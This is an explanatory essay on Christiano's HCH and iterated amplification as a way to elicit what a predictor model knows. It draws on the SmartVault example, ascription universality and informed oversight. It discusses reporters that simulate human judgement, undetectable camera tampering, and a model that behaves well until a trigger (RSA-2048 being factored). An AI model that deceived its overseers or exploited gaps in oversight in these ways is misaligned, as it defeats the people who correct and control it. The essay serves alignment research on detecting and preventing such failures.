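# Human deliberation amplified by AI assistants as a way to find out what a model knows

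## How a tree of humans and AI assistants is meant to reveal what a model knows

Eliciting latent knowledge is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems do what their operators intend. A model that predicts the world may use information that is missing from its output and that its overseers cannot see. The problem is how to train the model to report that information truthfully. One family of proposals aims to make the overseers more capable by giving a human many AI assistants to help answer hard questions. Each assistant answers roughly as the same human would with assistants of their own. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the idealised version in January 2016 and called it HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

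### The SmartVault

The usual illustration of the problem comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. The building has a camera and a vast array of sensors and actuators. No human knows how to work the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI system works them. The core of the system is a predictor, a model that takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would show next. A search procedure tries many action sequences. Humans, or a model trained to copy their ratings, judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the sequence whose video looks best.

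The ratings depend on the video alone, so a plan that ends with a glass copy on the pedestal, or with a camera that shows a false picture, earns the same high rating as a plan that keeps the diamond safe. The search can find such a plan without any intent to deceive, because it selects plans that produce good videos and tampering is one way to produce them. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and his co-authors decline to rely on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat every sensor at once, and partly because they dislike a situation in which the owner keeps buying sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own AI.

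Yet the predictor must represent the tampering somehow, since otherwise it could hardly have predicted that the camera would keep showing a diamond after the diamond was gone. Here, saying that the model "knows" something means only that it uses the information to predict. In the discussion under ARC's announcement of the report, Ajeya Cotra pointed out that humans might be unable to understand the thief's technology but could still easily understand that the diamond is no longer in the room. Overseers who could get an honest answer about whether the diamond is still there could reject the bad plans without understanding how they work.

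To get answers, the developers add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. The reporter is hard to train because the cases that matter are the ones that fool people, so nobody can label them. The baseline strategy is to label only easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and people can follow everything it does. Some of these cases include tampering, but only tampering clumsy enough for anyone to notice. The developers hope that a reporter that answers correctly in all of these cases will still answer honestly when a stronger AI operates the vault.

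Christiano and colleagues test this hope on a simplified case in which the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net consists of variables, arrows showing which variables depend on which, and probabilities for each dependence. Given the values of the observed variables, it yields probabilities for all the others. The two nets may use different variables. The human might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might have a separate variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point.

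One possible reporter, the direct translator, goes through the predictor's points, finds the diamond and names the human category that its position falls into. Another, the human simulator, does not use the predictor's picture of the vault. It works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

Write *x* for the video and actions, *z* for the predictor's internal state on seeing *x*, and *q* for a question. The direct translator computes D(*z*, *q*) and the human simulator computes S(*x*, *q*). Training lowers the average gap between the reporter's answers and the human labels on a training set. The developers picked that set so that the humans are right about everything in it. On every pair in the set, D and S therefore both equal the label, and both have zero error. A million more easy questions would leave them tied. For the question "Is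 the diamond in the vault?", the answers come out like this:

| Scene | Camera shows | Diamond is | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops a robber | Diamond | In the vault | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber walks out with the diamond | Empty pedestal | Gone | No | No | Yes |
| A robber tampers clumsily with the camera | An obviously false picture | Gone | No | No | Yes |
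| A strong AI's plan tampers undetectably | Diamond | Gone | No | Yes | No |

The argument doesn't show which reporter training would find. Gradient descent, the standard procedure that adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its error, might well produce the direct translator, and the ARC report acknowledges that translating may be the most natural way to answer. But the report requires a training strategy to work even in the worst case, so one plausible failure is enough to reject a proposal. The assumption that the two reporters score equally well is also generous to the direct translator, because if the human labels contain mistakes, the human simulator copies them and scores better.

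A training question could break the tie if its label were correct and an unaided person watching the video would answer incorrectly. The assisted human might be able to supply that label.

### Humans consulting HCH

Let H(*q*, A) stand for the answer a particular human H gives to question *q* when H can put questions of their own to some machine A. HCH is the case in which the machine perfectly imitates H with access to that same machine:

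HCH(*q*) = H(*q*, HCH)

Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes this as an infinite tree of humans in boxes. Each human can break a question into parts, pass the parts to other boxes and get answers back immediately. Zhu interprets the idea as an attempt to capture what H would think about a topic given unlimited time.

The equation alone does not define a unique process. If H passes every question along unchanged, then H(*q*, A) is A(*q*), and any machine satisfies the equation. To avoid this, H has to answer simple questions directly and pass down only questions simpler than the one received. A limit on depth removes the ambiguity altogether. Let HCH₀(*q*) be H's unaided answer and let HCHₙ(*q*) = H(*q*, HCHₙ₋₁). Each level is then defined by the one below it, down to H working alone.

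*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a non-profit that studied how people divide up thinking tasks, makes the tree finite by capping the total number of calls. HCH is the limit with no cap. A worker who asks a sub-question passes on part of their budget of calls and gets back any unused calls with the answer. Each worker has 15 minutes, and their clock pauses while they wait for an answer. Otherwise the whole tree would have to finish within the first worker's 15 minutes, and delegation would gain nothing. In Ought's example, the first worker has to calculate 351 × 5019 and asks for 300 × 5019, among other pieces. A new copy of H who sees only that piece works it out.

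### One tree, from the root down

For a harder example, suppose the vault has carried out a plan of several hundred actions, and the recorded video ends with the diamond on its pedestal. The root question is: "Does the last minute of this video show what is really in the vault?" H has 15 minutes and may ask five sub-questions. These would be sensible ones:

1. Which of the actions affect the camera, its wiring or the computer that handles its picture?
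2. Does the video contain signs of a copy, such as frames that repeat or shadows that stay put when the light moves?
3. Do the vault's other sensors, for instance a scale under the pedestal, agree with the picture throughout?
4. At which moments could somebody have reached the pedestal?
5. What would a thief have to do to leave exactly this video behind, and did the vault's actions include those steps?

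Each sub-question goes to another copy of H, who also has 15 minutes and can ask five sub-questions. The copy that gets the first sub-question can't study several hundred actions in that time either, so it splits the list into four parts, asks which devices each part affects, and uses the fifth sub-question to ask how the picture gets from the camera to the recorder. The splitting continues until, six levels below the root, a copy receives a page of a manual and the question "Does command 212 restart the image processor?" and answers it without help.

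The answers are then passed back up the tree. The answer to the first sub-question might be that command 212 restarted the image processor for two seconds, and the answer to the third might be that the scale gave no reading for the same two seconds. Either alone could be a routine fault. The person at the root sees both, and so has reason to answer that the video probably does not show what is in the vault, even though no one in the tree has read the whole plan.

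The tree has one person at the root, then 5, 25, 125, 625, 3,125 and 15,625 on the levels below. That makes (5⁷ − 1)/(5 − 1) = 19,531 consultations, four fifths of them at the bottom level. At 15 minutes each, they take about 4,883 hours, or nearly two and a half years of one person's full-time work. With enough people, all seven levels could be finished in under two hours if everyone sends out all five sub-questions together. The total labour would be the same, and one more level would multiply it by five, to about 24,400 hours.

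All that work produces a single label. Ten thousand labels, a small training set for machine learning, would take almost 49 million hours. The five and the six are arbitrary, and a shallower tree would take less time, but it would also reveal less of what the model knows.

### Consultations that continue

In the tree above, every exchange is one question and one answer. If the root person wants to know whether command 212 came before or after the lights flickered, the copy who studied the commands is no longer there to ask, and a new copy would have to start from nothing. Christiano later described a version without this restriction, which he called strong HCH.

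Ought describes the mechanism using pointers, which are labels for a consultant in a particular state. A person who opens a consultation gets a pointer, say @1, to the consultant's current state. Sending a message to @1 returns a reply and a second pointer, @2, to the consultant's state after the exchange. The asker can write to @2 to continue the conversation, or return to @1 and ask something else as if the first exchange had never happened. Questions can also contain pointers, so the root person could give the copy examining the video a pointer to the copy who knows the commands, and the two could confer. Zhu's account includes a shared external memory that everyone in the tree can read and write.

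Zhu argues that strong HCH can carry out any computation that a computer can, and so escapes any limits of the one-shot structure. According to Ought's analysis, one-shot questions are enough to reach the same power if people can pass along pointers to data, such as a reference to a long list that nobody has to read in full. It is therefore not obvious what continuing conversations add in principle, though they might help in practice. Most readers take "HCH" to mean the basic tree, but Zhu reports that Christiano came to use it for the strong version, so an objection to one-shot questions may not apply to the scheme that Christiano has in mind.

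### Training the assistants

Nobody can imitate a person perfectly or pay for 19,531 consultations per label, so the practical proposal replaces the lower levels of the tree with a trained model. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes this as alternating between two steps, amplification and distillation. Developers first train an assistant, A[0], to do what H does. In the amplification step, H works with many copies of A[0]. This combination, Amplify(H, A[0]), makes better decisions than H alone but takes more time and computation. In the distillation step, the developers train a new model, A[1], to quickly give the answers that the combination would have given. H then works with copies of A[1], the developers distil the result into A[2], and so on.

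Cotra compares this with AlphaGo Zero, the program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves, a search runs the network many times to find a better move, and training teaches the network to predict the search's choice directly. An important difference is that the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas the only standard for a good answer about the SmartVault is how H splits up questions and combines the replies.

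A[0] stands in for a person at the bottom of the tree, A[1] for a person with five helpers below them, and A[6] for the entire tree of 19,531 people. Each training example takes 15 minutes of human time in every round, because H does one consultation and the current assistant answers the five sub-questions. With 10,000 examples in each of seven rounds, the human work takes 17,500 hours, compared with 49 million for running the trees in full. This saving assumes that every round copies its target exactly, but small errors could build up from round to round.

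Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tried the method on a small scale. Their system ran several processes at the same time rather than in separate rounds. In one, H took a question, asked the current assistant X a fixed number of sub-questions, and used the replies to write a final answer. The system recorded the transcripts, and a second model, H′, learned from them to imitate H's sub-questions and final answers. H′ then took H's place and, with X answering the sub-questions, produced large numbers of question-and-answer pairs, on which X trained. At first X answered at random, so H got no useful help from it. Once X learned to answer easy questions, its answers made slightly harder questions feasible, so the answers X trained on kept improving as X did.

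The tasks were five algorithmic puzzles, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 and applying a permutation up to 64 times. X learned them almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. The method needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems.

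This is decent evidence that the training loop can be stable with no outside source of correct answers. As the paper acknowledges, the results cannot show whether people could split up real questions, because the "human" in the experiments was a hand-written program that split each puzzle in a known way. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the work, described the idea as in its very early stages. In real use, X would have to train on both the questions people care about and every kind of sub-question that might come up inside the tree, and the designers would have to work out in advance what those sub-questions are.

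The trained assistant also differs from the tree. Each training step uses only one layer of splitting, and X can reach the answer in a different way, including by shortcuts that solve the problem without splitting it. Zhu stresses that the process never contains an agent whose thinking resembles HCH. HCH describes what the answers are supposed to approximate. He also warns against treating the scheme as just repeated imitation, since Christiano's plan relies on further training in which the amplified overseer inspects how the new model thinks and penalises it for anything subversive.

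### Where the tree enters

The assisted human can contribute to the SmartVault problem at two places.

To get better labels, the ARC report first considers letting a trusted human operate the vault and try to fool other people. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer watching the video thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no trace of those, and concludes that all is well. The operator's label is correct where the observer's would have been wrong, so a reporter that imitates the observer loses points. But a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred flaws, loses none, even though it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

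Christiano and colleagues introduce AI assistants here, and amplification is one of several ways to train them. The assistants help the human learn new things about the world, run the vault with that better understanding, and label what happened. A model can then no longer fit the training set by simulating an unaided person, however thorough that person is. The ARC report assumes, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest and do their best.

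A reporter that simulates the assisted human still fits the training data. This does not matter if the tree already takes account of everything the predictor knows, a property Christiano calls universality, because imitating the tree and translating the predictor then give the same answers. If the predictor knows something the tree does not, undetectable tampering is possible again.

In the first arrangement, the people in the tree study the vault, its actions and its video. They could also study the predictor's internal variables. The root question would then be which of those variables track the diamond, and a sub-question might be whether a certain group of them changes when the diamond moves but the predicted picture stays the same. The ARC report compares this to people whose universe is a simulation receiving its source code from the aliens running it. Discovering the rules unaided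 might have taken them tens of thousands of years. With the code, and the chance to watch it produce scenes they recognise, they might match its parts to everyday objects in a few years.

Even a few years is too long to spend on each question, and Christiano and colleagues do not expect anyone to run the procedure in full. They want a convincingly detailed account of how a team of humans or an amplification tree, given enough time, would recognise the right match between the predictor's variables and human concepts. Developers could then try to turn that method into a score for training the reporter. In an approach Zhu describes, a resource-intensive overseer examines the model's reasoning thoroughly on only a few randomly chosen occasions, and the penalty for deception is severe enough that the model does better by answering honestly every time. Both approaches require the tree to make sense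 of what it finds inside the model, which Zhu lists among the major unsolved problems of Christiano's programme.

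## The case that a large enough tree can know what the model knows

The tree would have to understand a predictor that no single person in it understands. Christiano has two reasons for thinking it could. He argues by induction that each new assistant can be as trustworthy as the last and more capable. He also conjectures that the tree is universal, in which case the assistants keep becoming more capable until the tree knows what the predictor knows.

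### From a weak assistant to a strong one

An assistant is trustworthy if it does its honest best to help H. The induction starts with A[0], a weak assistant. H can do anything A[0] can do, so H can check its work, and such a limited system has little ability to fool anyone. This step rests on the least demanding premise in the argument, that developers can get a weak model to behave well with ordinary training methods.

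The next step is amplification, in which H works with several copies of A[0]. In the example from *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, H is a personal assistant who has one copy look for a time for the client's recurring meetings, another choose lunch, and another balance the client's budget. H still decides what to ask and what to do with the replies, so the team should be as trustworthy as H and more capable. This assumes that splitting up a problem produces better answers and that a group of trustworthy members is trustworthy as a group.

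Distilling the team into A[1] rests on the premise that training passes on the team's good conduct along with its skill, even for questions that never came up in training. The team is more capable than the model it is training, which puts it in a good position to notice if the model does something wrong. Writing T(S) for "S is trustworthy", the argument is:

T(A[0])

T(A[n]) ⇒ T(Amplify(H, A[n]))

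T(Amplify(H, A[n])) ⇒ T(A[n+1])

It follows that A[n] is trustworthy for every n. The scheme is attractive because nobody ever has to supervise a system far more capable than they are. A[6] may be much more capable than H, but H supervises it with the help of copies of A[5].

The induction does not show how capable the assistants become. A quantity can rise at every step without passing some limit, as the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ... never reaches 1. If some reasoning works but no arrangement of people can follow it, the assistants' capability will level off below that of a predictor that uses such reasoning.

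Distillation has a related gap. To be competitive, developers will probably have to reward the new model for good answers however it reaches them, since a model that only copies the team would miss whatever that training adds. But a model trained this way may learn things the team doesn't know, and then the team can't be relied on to catch it misbehaving. Both gaps would close if the overseer always knew at least as much as the model.

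### What it means to know everything a computation knows

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tries to define this by comparing a question-answering system A, such as the tree, with a computation C, such as the predictor. He calls his definition "ascription universality", an awkward name he chose partly to signal that it is preliminary.

Anyone can find out what A believes by asking it. If it answers "Are there infinitely many twin primes?" with "Probably, though it's hard to be sure", that is its belief. C may not answer questions, so Christiano allows many ways of ascribing beliefs to it. One is to treat C as having a goal. If a program receives a chess position and we assume it is trying to win, its move is evidence of which lines of play it expects to succeed. Another is to look at how its output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for 113327, and would have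 output 0 had the number been composite, then in this sense it knows that 113327 is prime. The same methods apply to parts of a program.

A has to be better informed than C under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to C. "Better informed" can't mean closer to the truth on every question, because even true information sometimes moves an estimate in the wrong direction. A falling barometer is good evidence of rain, and some of the days that follow are dry. Christiano therefore defines the comparison from the viewpoint of an observer. Let 𝔼 stand for the observer's expectations, 𝔼¹ for A's and 𝔼² for C's. Then 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if

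𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. Φ is a piece of information about what A and C believe. Roughly, it is nice if it is simple and concerns a limited number of their beliefs, each to within some margin. In words, whatever the observer learns about the two sets of beliefs, the observer's best guess about X is the estimate they expect from A. An observer who hears that A's estimate is about *x* and C's is about *y* goes with *x*.

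In a small example, an observer knows of 100 plans that all end with a diamond in the camera's picture. Eighty leave the real diamond in the vault and 20 hide a theft. X is 1 if the real diamond is in the vault and 0 if it is gone. The predictor C distinguishes the two kinds of plan, so it gives X = 1 a probability of 1 for the 80 and 0 for the 20. An overseer who sees only the video says 0.8 every time. An overseer who can also read the predictor's variables gives the same probabilities as the predictor.

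| What the observer learns about a plan | Observer's expectation of X | Overseer who sees only the video | Overseer who also reads the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The predictor's probability is below 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| The predictor's probability is above 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

The first overseer is perfectly calibrated, since the diamond is there in 80% of the cases where it gives a probability of 0.8. But it does not dominate the predictor, because its estimate is no longer the best guess once the observer learns what the predictor believes. The second overseer passes this test for the diamond, but to dominate the predictor outright, it would have to pass for every other quantity too.

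An overseer can dominate C and still disagree with it. For example, if the overseer has read the scale under the pedestal and the predictor lacks that reading, the observer should follow the overseer's estimate when it differs from the predictor's.

No single A can dominate every computation, because there is always a more sophisticated one. Christiano therefore lets the overseer grow with the computation C it oversees, and writes it as A[C]. A family of such systems is universal if A[C] dominates C for every C. He wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C, since universality would be easy to achieve but not very useful if A[C] could be vastly larger. He hopes, for example, that for some constant *k* greater than 1, max-HCH with a budget of *kn* dominates max-HCH with a budget of *n*. Max-HCH is a variant of HCH in which a perfect search supplies the tree with the most informative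 advice. He has similar hopes for debate, in which AI systems argue opposing answers before a human judge.

Perfect search doesn't exist, so Christiano also considered practical versions in which A[C] can inspect C. For example, its AI assistants might share the predictor's weights and activations throughout training. This leaves the questions of whether the procedure would be universal with perfect search, and whether inspection is good enough to replace that search. Christiano concentrated on the first. He thought none of his practical versions was plausibly universal without some further idea.

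### Why a trick should fail

Suppose C proposes a computer design with a backdoor that would let an attacker take over the machine. If C has good reason to expect the backdoor to work, we can ascribe that belief to C, so an overseer that dominates C already takes it into account. The same is true of a plan that exploits a predictable flaw in the overseer's reasoning, such as a habit of overlooking certain kinds of consequences.

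Christiano claims that C has no expected advantage over A[C]. C might still win by luck if it makes an assumption that A[C] considers silly but that happens to be true. A search through a great many computations may well find one that gets lucky in this way. Christiano answers that the overseer should then dominate the whole process, including the search.

The guarantee also depends on what the observer knows. Engineers who conclude that their overseer dominates C have reason not to expect a successful trick, but a better-informed person might still expect one. Christiano thinks this is good enough, because the worry about AI safety is an expectation that something bad will happen, and a technique that removes the grounds for that expectation deals with the problem that motivated the work. That seems a fair standard for deciding what to build, but meeting it doesn't show that the system is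 safe.

A stranger consequence is that A has to know everything the observer knows. In the comments on the post, one reader pointed out that the equation fails if X is a random number that the observer has just thought of. The reader suggested a weaker condition, which requires only that, once the observer has heard A's estimate of X, further information about A's and C's beliefs makes no difference:

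𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X]] = 𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X], Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

Christiano replied with a counterexample, given here with two boxes. Box 0 contains the number 0 and box 1 contains the number 1. A and C both know this, but the observer doesn't. The observer has tossed a coin to choose a box and got box 1, but neither A nor C knows the result. X is the number in the chosen box. A's estimate of X is 0.5, which doesn't help the observer decide between 0 and 1. Hearing what C believes about box 1 would then settle the question. So C's beliefs add something to A's estimate even though A knows everything C knows, and the weaker condition fails too. Christiano would prefer a definition without an observer, probably one based on justified belief, but he notes that philosophers have worked on very similar problems without making enough progress for his purposes.

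### Whether people could follow unfamiliar reasoning

Christiano bases his case that a tree could be universal on a series of imagined computations. In most of them, C searches for a program *f* that correctly predicts a set of past answers, then uses *f* on new questions. This is close to how machine learning produces a predictor.

The easiest kind of *f* makes short chains of deductions from rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". People in the tree can follow the same deductions, so they can work out how well the rules account for the past answers. By Bayes' theorem,

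P(rules | data) = P(data | rules) × P(rules) / P(data)

Rules become more credible when they make the data likely. The tree can then apply them to new questions and reach the same conclusions as *f*.

Suppose *f* simulates a room atom by atom, and Alice and Bob are in the room. The simulation implies a lot about them, though it represents only atoms. The tree needs what Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis, which links arrangements of atoms to facts about people, and it can test candidates against what it already knows about Alice and Bob. In the SmartVault, the bridging hypothesis would link the predictor's points in space to the statement "the diamond is in the vault". Christiano hopes that finding the bridge isn't much harder than finding the simulation was. He reasons that if low-level physics explains many high-level facts, it must already contain part of the connection.

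His most demanding example is a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a large square table of numbers. The number in row *i* and column *j* could stand for the probability that two statements, X(*i*) and X(*j*), are both true. The numbers have to satisfy constraints that would hold for such probabilities. For instance, if X(*i*) and X(*j*) together imply X(*k*), the entry for *i* and *j* can't be larger than the entry for *i* and *k*. Among the tables that fit the constraints, the program picks the one with the largest log determinant and reads its forecast from the top-left corner.

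Past data can confirm only the corner of the table. The rest might describe the world accurately, or it might mean nothing. But the constraints match the rules that real probabilities follow, and the forecasts come true. The hypothesis that the table describes the world, once the rows have the right labels, explains both facts. Christiano hopes that this makes it simpler than two separate explanations. If so, a careful Bayesian would come to believe it and could use the other entries too.

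The tree needn't understand everything about how a model works. Christiano's example is linear regression, which is far easier to run than to replace with a model designed by hand, but probably doesn't know anything you don't. People in the tree may also rely on an intuition just because it has a good record. The tree has to know more when the intuition also implies facts that nobody can check. If the mathematician Ramanujan's intuitions about theorems kept being proved right, and also suggested facts that nobody could verify, the tree would have to know those facts too. The SmartVault predictor is a similar case, because people can check its predicted videos against the cameras but can't check its picture of what lies behind them.

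*f* may also design a new method of reasoning, *g*, and use it with little or no testing, so that *g* has no good record to justify it. But if the tree dominates *f*, it knows whatever reasons *f* has for trusting *g* and can start from them when it examines *g*. Christiano is tentatively optimistic about this case and worries much more about opaque methods that simply work.

He describes his reasoning about the table as speculative, and it skips a step. In the hard cases, he mostly asks what a sophisticated Bayesian would conclude, and such a reasoner can consider every candidate bridge with sensible starting probabilities. Even if the evidence favours the right bridge, copies of H with 15 minutes each might not find it. The examples make it harder to claim that an alien-looking model must be beyond human understanding in principle, but they give much less reason to think that a tree small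 enough to run in practice would understand it.

### Which beliefs count

Christiano calls ascribing beliefs to C the most informal step in his definition, and much of the criticism concerns it. If every way of ascribing beliefs counted, nothing could be universal. For example, a program that prints "yes" whatever the input will print "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true. A generous interpreter could then credit the program with knowing the theorem, even though all the reasoning was the interpreter's. Christiano's rule of thumb is that a reasonable ascription doesn't do the hard reasoning itself, but he gives examples of this rather than a precise test. A test that is too strict would be dangerous for the SmartVault, because if the predictor's information about the missing diamond didn't count as a belief, an overseer could meet the definition without knowing that the diamond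 was gone. The prime number example raises another problem. The number 113327 could not have been composite, and Christiano is unsure whether anyone can make precise what the program "would have" done if it had been.

One commenter objected that a system's outputs can't settle what it believes unless we already know how it falls short of perfect rationality, so whoever interprets the outputs is prescribing the beliefs. Christiano's definition avoids part of this problem because it doesn't require anyone to find the one true set of beliefs. A[C] has to compete with every reasonable set, and he expects the crazier ones to be easier to beat. For example, it would be harmless to say that a program for adding numbers has beliefs about what will please God, because none of the program's computation goes into making those beliefs accurate. But the objection still applies to the word "reasonable",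 which the definition depends on heavily.

Evan Hubinger found a different gap in *Nuances with ascription universality* (2019). A lookup table that stores all the answers of a system deceiving its developers would do the same damage as the system, but it contains no reasoning to which anyone could ascribe a deceptive belief. Nobody expects real systems to be giant lookup tables, but Hubinger worries that training could still put unsafe behaviour into a model that does no such reasoning when it runs. He gives distillation as a realistic example. Christiano replied that the table is easy to dominate and that the overseer should be trying to dominate the training process that produced it. This repairs the definition but makes the practical task much bigger. As Hubinger points out, even perfect tools for seeing inside a finished model might not be enough if the training process stays opaque.

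Hubinger also described universality differently, as the honesty of a single system, meaning that what the system says contains as much information as any other way of ascribing beliefs to it. Christiano thought this was probably the better approach in the long run, and said that Geoffrey Irving, then at OpenAI, used the name "belief closure" for a similar property. The two descriptions are not equivalent, as a reader pointed out in October 2019 in *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?* For example, the state of a streetlight that comes on automatically in the dark tells you everything the streetlight could be said to believe, so it is perfectly honest, but it would be useless as an overseer. The reader's best guess was that Hubinger's wording describes the computation C and Christiano's describes the overseer's advantage over it. On that reading,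 the reporter needs to be honest in the way the streetlight is, and the tree needs to know enough to check that it is.

### Rewarding honest answers

Informed oversight is the problem of judging a model's output well enough that the model has no reason to mislead its judge. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an agent that produces an action *y* and an overseer, B, that cares about the true value U(*y*) and gives a reward B(*y*). If the agent can't predict how B(*y*) will differ from U(*y*), then B(*y*) is an efficient estimate of U(*y*) relative to the agent, and the agent does best by trying to maximize U(*y*). An overseer smarter than the agent can still fail. For example, a well-read critic might reward a model for a story that seems original, without realising that the model copied it from an obscure book.

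*Informed oversight* also considers the obvious remedy of showing the overseer the agent's thought processes, but the overseer then has to understand how the agent's mind works. For example, a person can watch the bits move across a computer's interface without being able to tell whether an attack is under way.

An overseer that dominates the agent would have the missing understanding. Suppose it rewards each action *a* with its own estimate of the action's value, 𝔼¹[U(*a*)], and the agent picks *a*₁ over *a*₂ because *a*₁ earns more. Put X = U(*a*₁) − U(*a*₂), and let Φ be the information that the overseer's estimate of X is positive. By the definition of dominance,

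𝔼[X | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ] > 0

So the observer also expects *a*₁ to be the better action. Learning what the agent privately believes would not change this, because the equation still holds when Φ includes information about the agent's beliefs.

The 100 plans show how this would change the reporter's training. Suppose the reporter answers "Is the diamond in the vault?" for each plan, and its reward is the probability the overseer gives to the answer being correct. A direct translator says "yes" for 80 plans and "no" for 20. A human simulator says "yes" for all 100, since the video always shows a diamond. If the overseer sees only the video, the direct translator gets a total reward of 80 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.2 = 68 and the human simulator gets 100 × 0.8 = 80, so training pushes the reporter towards the wrong answers. If the overseer reads the predictor, the direct translator gets 100 and the human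 simulator still gets 80, so training favours the direct translator.

Christiano argues against having overseers reject everything they don't understand, because some actions have good results for reasons that are very hard to discover, and a system that never takes them will lose to one that does. Amplifying the overseer may not help, because by the time the overseer can explain those actions, a stronger model will have found others the overseer can't explain. He also doesn't think asking the model for its reasons is enough, because overseers sometimes need help seeing why an action is bad, and a model can know things from complicated patterns in its training data that an explanation would not reveal.

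Christiano thinks an overseer that costs ten times as much as the model is affordable if it evaluates fewer than a tenth of the model's actions.

Informed oversight alone would not complete the distillation step. A model might have learned to behave well until it sees that somebody has factored RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody yet knows how to factor it. During training, the model arguably would not know that it will misbehave later, so an overseer could know everything the model knows and still miss the problem. Developers would also need a way to search for situations in which the model would behave differently.

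### Three meanings of HCH

Arguments about whether "HCH works" are often about different things. Adam Shimi, in *Epistemology of HCH*, separates three ways of reading the term.

Christiano first used the idea to define a person's considered judgment as what they would conclude after a few days on a question, with all their usual tools and an oracle that gives their considered judgment on any other question. Nobody has observed this process, so Shimi suggests testing the definition against clear intuitions about good judgment, such as that it should draw on many perspectives. The claim that H would endorse the tree's answers concerns this ideal, and so does the amplification step's premise that a trustworthy H with trustworthy helpers forms a trustworthy team. Joe Collman's argument about debate, which Shimi extends to HCH, counts against the ideal because an altruistic H asked a minor question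 might reply with a cure for cancer instead, which would be admirable but would not answer the question.

On another reading, HCH is a scheme for developers to approximate. Shimi contrasts it with coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal that defines what people truly want as what they would want if they had all the facts, enough time and enough self-knowledge to catch their own biases. That proposal doesn't say how to build anything that reaches its target, whereas HCH gives developers a structure to copy. Claims about cost, competitiveness and distillation concern this reading, as do Ought's experiments with real people. Those experiments can show how well a finite version performs, but they cannot show that H would endorse the infinite version's answers.

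On the remaining reading, HCH is a model of computation, like a Turing machine, and H is a component whose properties are assumed. Abram Demski, for example, compared HCH with a type of machine that can consult an oracle about its own behaviour, and found no reason to expect HCH to have certain guarantees of rationality by default. Zhu's claim that strong HCH can carry out any computation also uses this reading.

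That last claim doesn't prove universality. A large enough tree could run the predictor by hand, with each person doing a few multiplications, and produce exactly the same video as the predictor, showing the diamond on its pedestal. Nobody in the tree would know that the diamond was gone.

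## The case that short consultations do not add up

Critics suspect that a tree of people who each think briefly could match a powerful model only by carrying out the predictor's computations by hand. Some doubt that short consultations can add up to deep understanding at all. Others doubt that trustworthy people would necessarily make a trustworthy tree. These are separate objections, since a tree could be capable or harmless without being both.

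An example helps with both. Suppose a group has to work out calculus, and nobody in it knows any. One person spends a day on the problem, writes notes and leaves for good. The next day a stranger with the same schooling reads the notes, adds to them and leaves too. Ought calls this kind of arrangement iteration, and writes it for three people as

H(*x*, 0, H(*x*, 1, H(*x*, 2, "init")))

Here *x* is the problem, the number is how many people are still to come, and "init" is the blank notebook that the first person receives. The method works only if people can read and write the notes in the time they have. In HCH the notes travel up and down a tree instead of along a line, but each person still has to read and write them in the time available.

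### What a person can learn in a day

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the best-known version of the objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which he published with Christiano's replies inserted. He imagines copies of a person who knows only arithmetic. Each copy has a single day and is bright enough to understand algebra by the end of it. Yudkowsky asks how a system of such people could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks.

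Ordinary training uses slopes, which measure how much the network's error changes when one parameter changes slightly. The Hessian is a table showing how each slope changes with each parameter. For a network with a million parameters, it has a trillion entries. The Hessian-free method finds the table's effect in one direction without writing the table out. For example, if the error is *x*² + 3*xy*, the slopes are 2*x* + 3*y* and 3*x*. When *x* and *y* are both 1, the slopes are 5 and 3. Raising *x* to 1.1 changes them to 5.2 and 3.3. Dividing the changes by 0.1 gives 2 and 3, which is one column of the table.

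Anyone who knows arithmetic can do that last division, but seeing why it is worth doing takes much more knowledge. Yudkowsky picked the method because he sees no everyday comparison that would explain it well enough for engineering work. Acceleration gives people some grasp of a second derivative, but he knows of no similar comparison for this method. Even if a good one existed, someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

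The limit is a day because developers could not collect enough training examples if each one took a month. Yudkowsky objects much less to a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano, which he thinks could do good things. He also understood that the practical scheme would start with agents less capable than an average person, and he isn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

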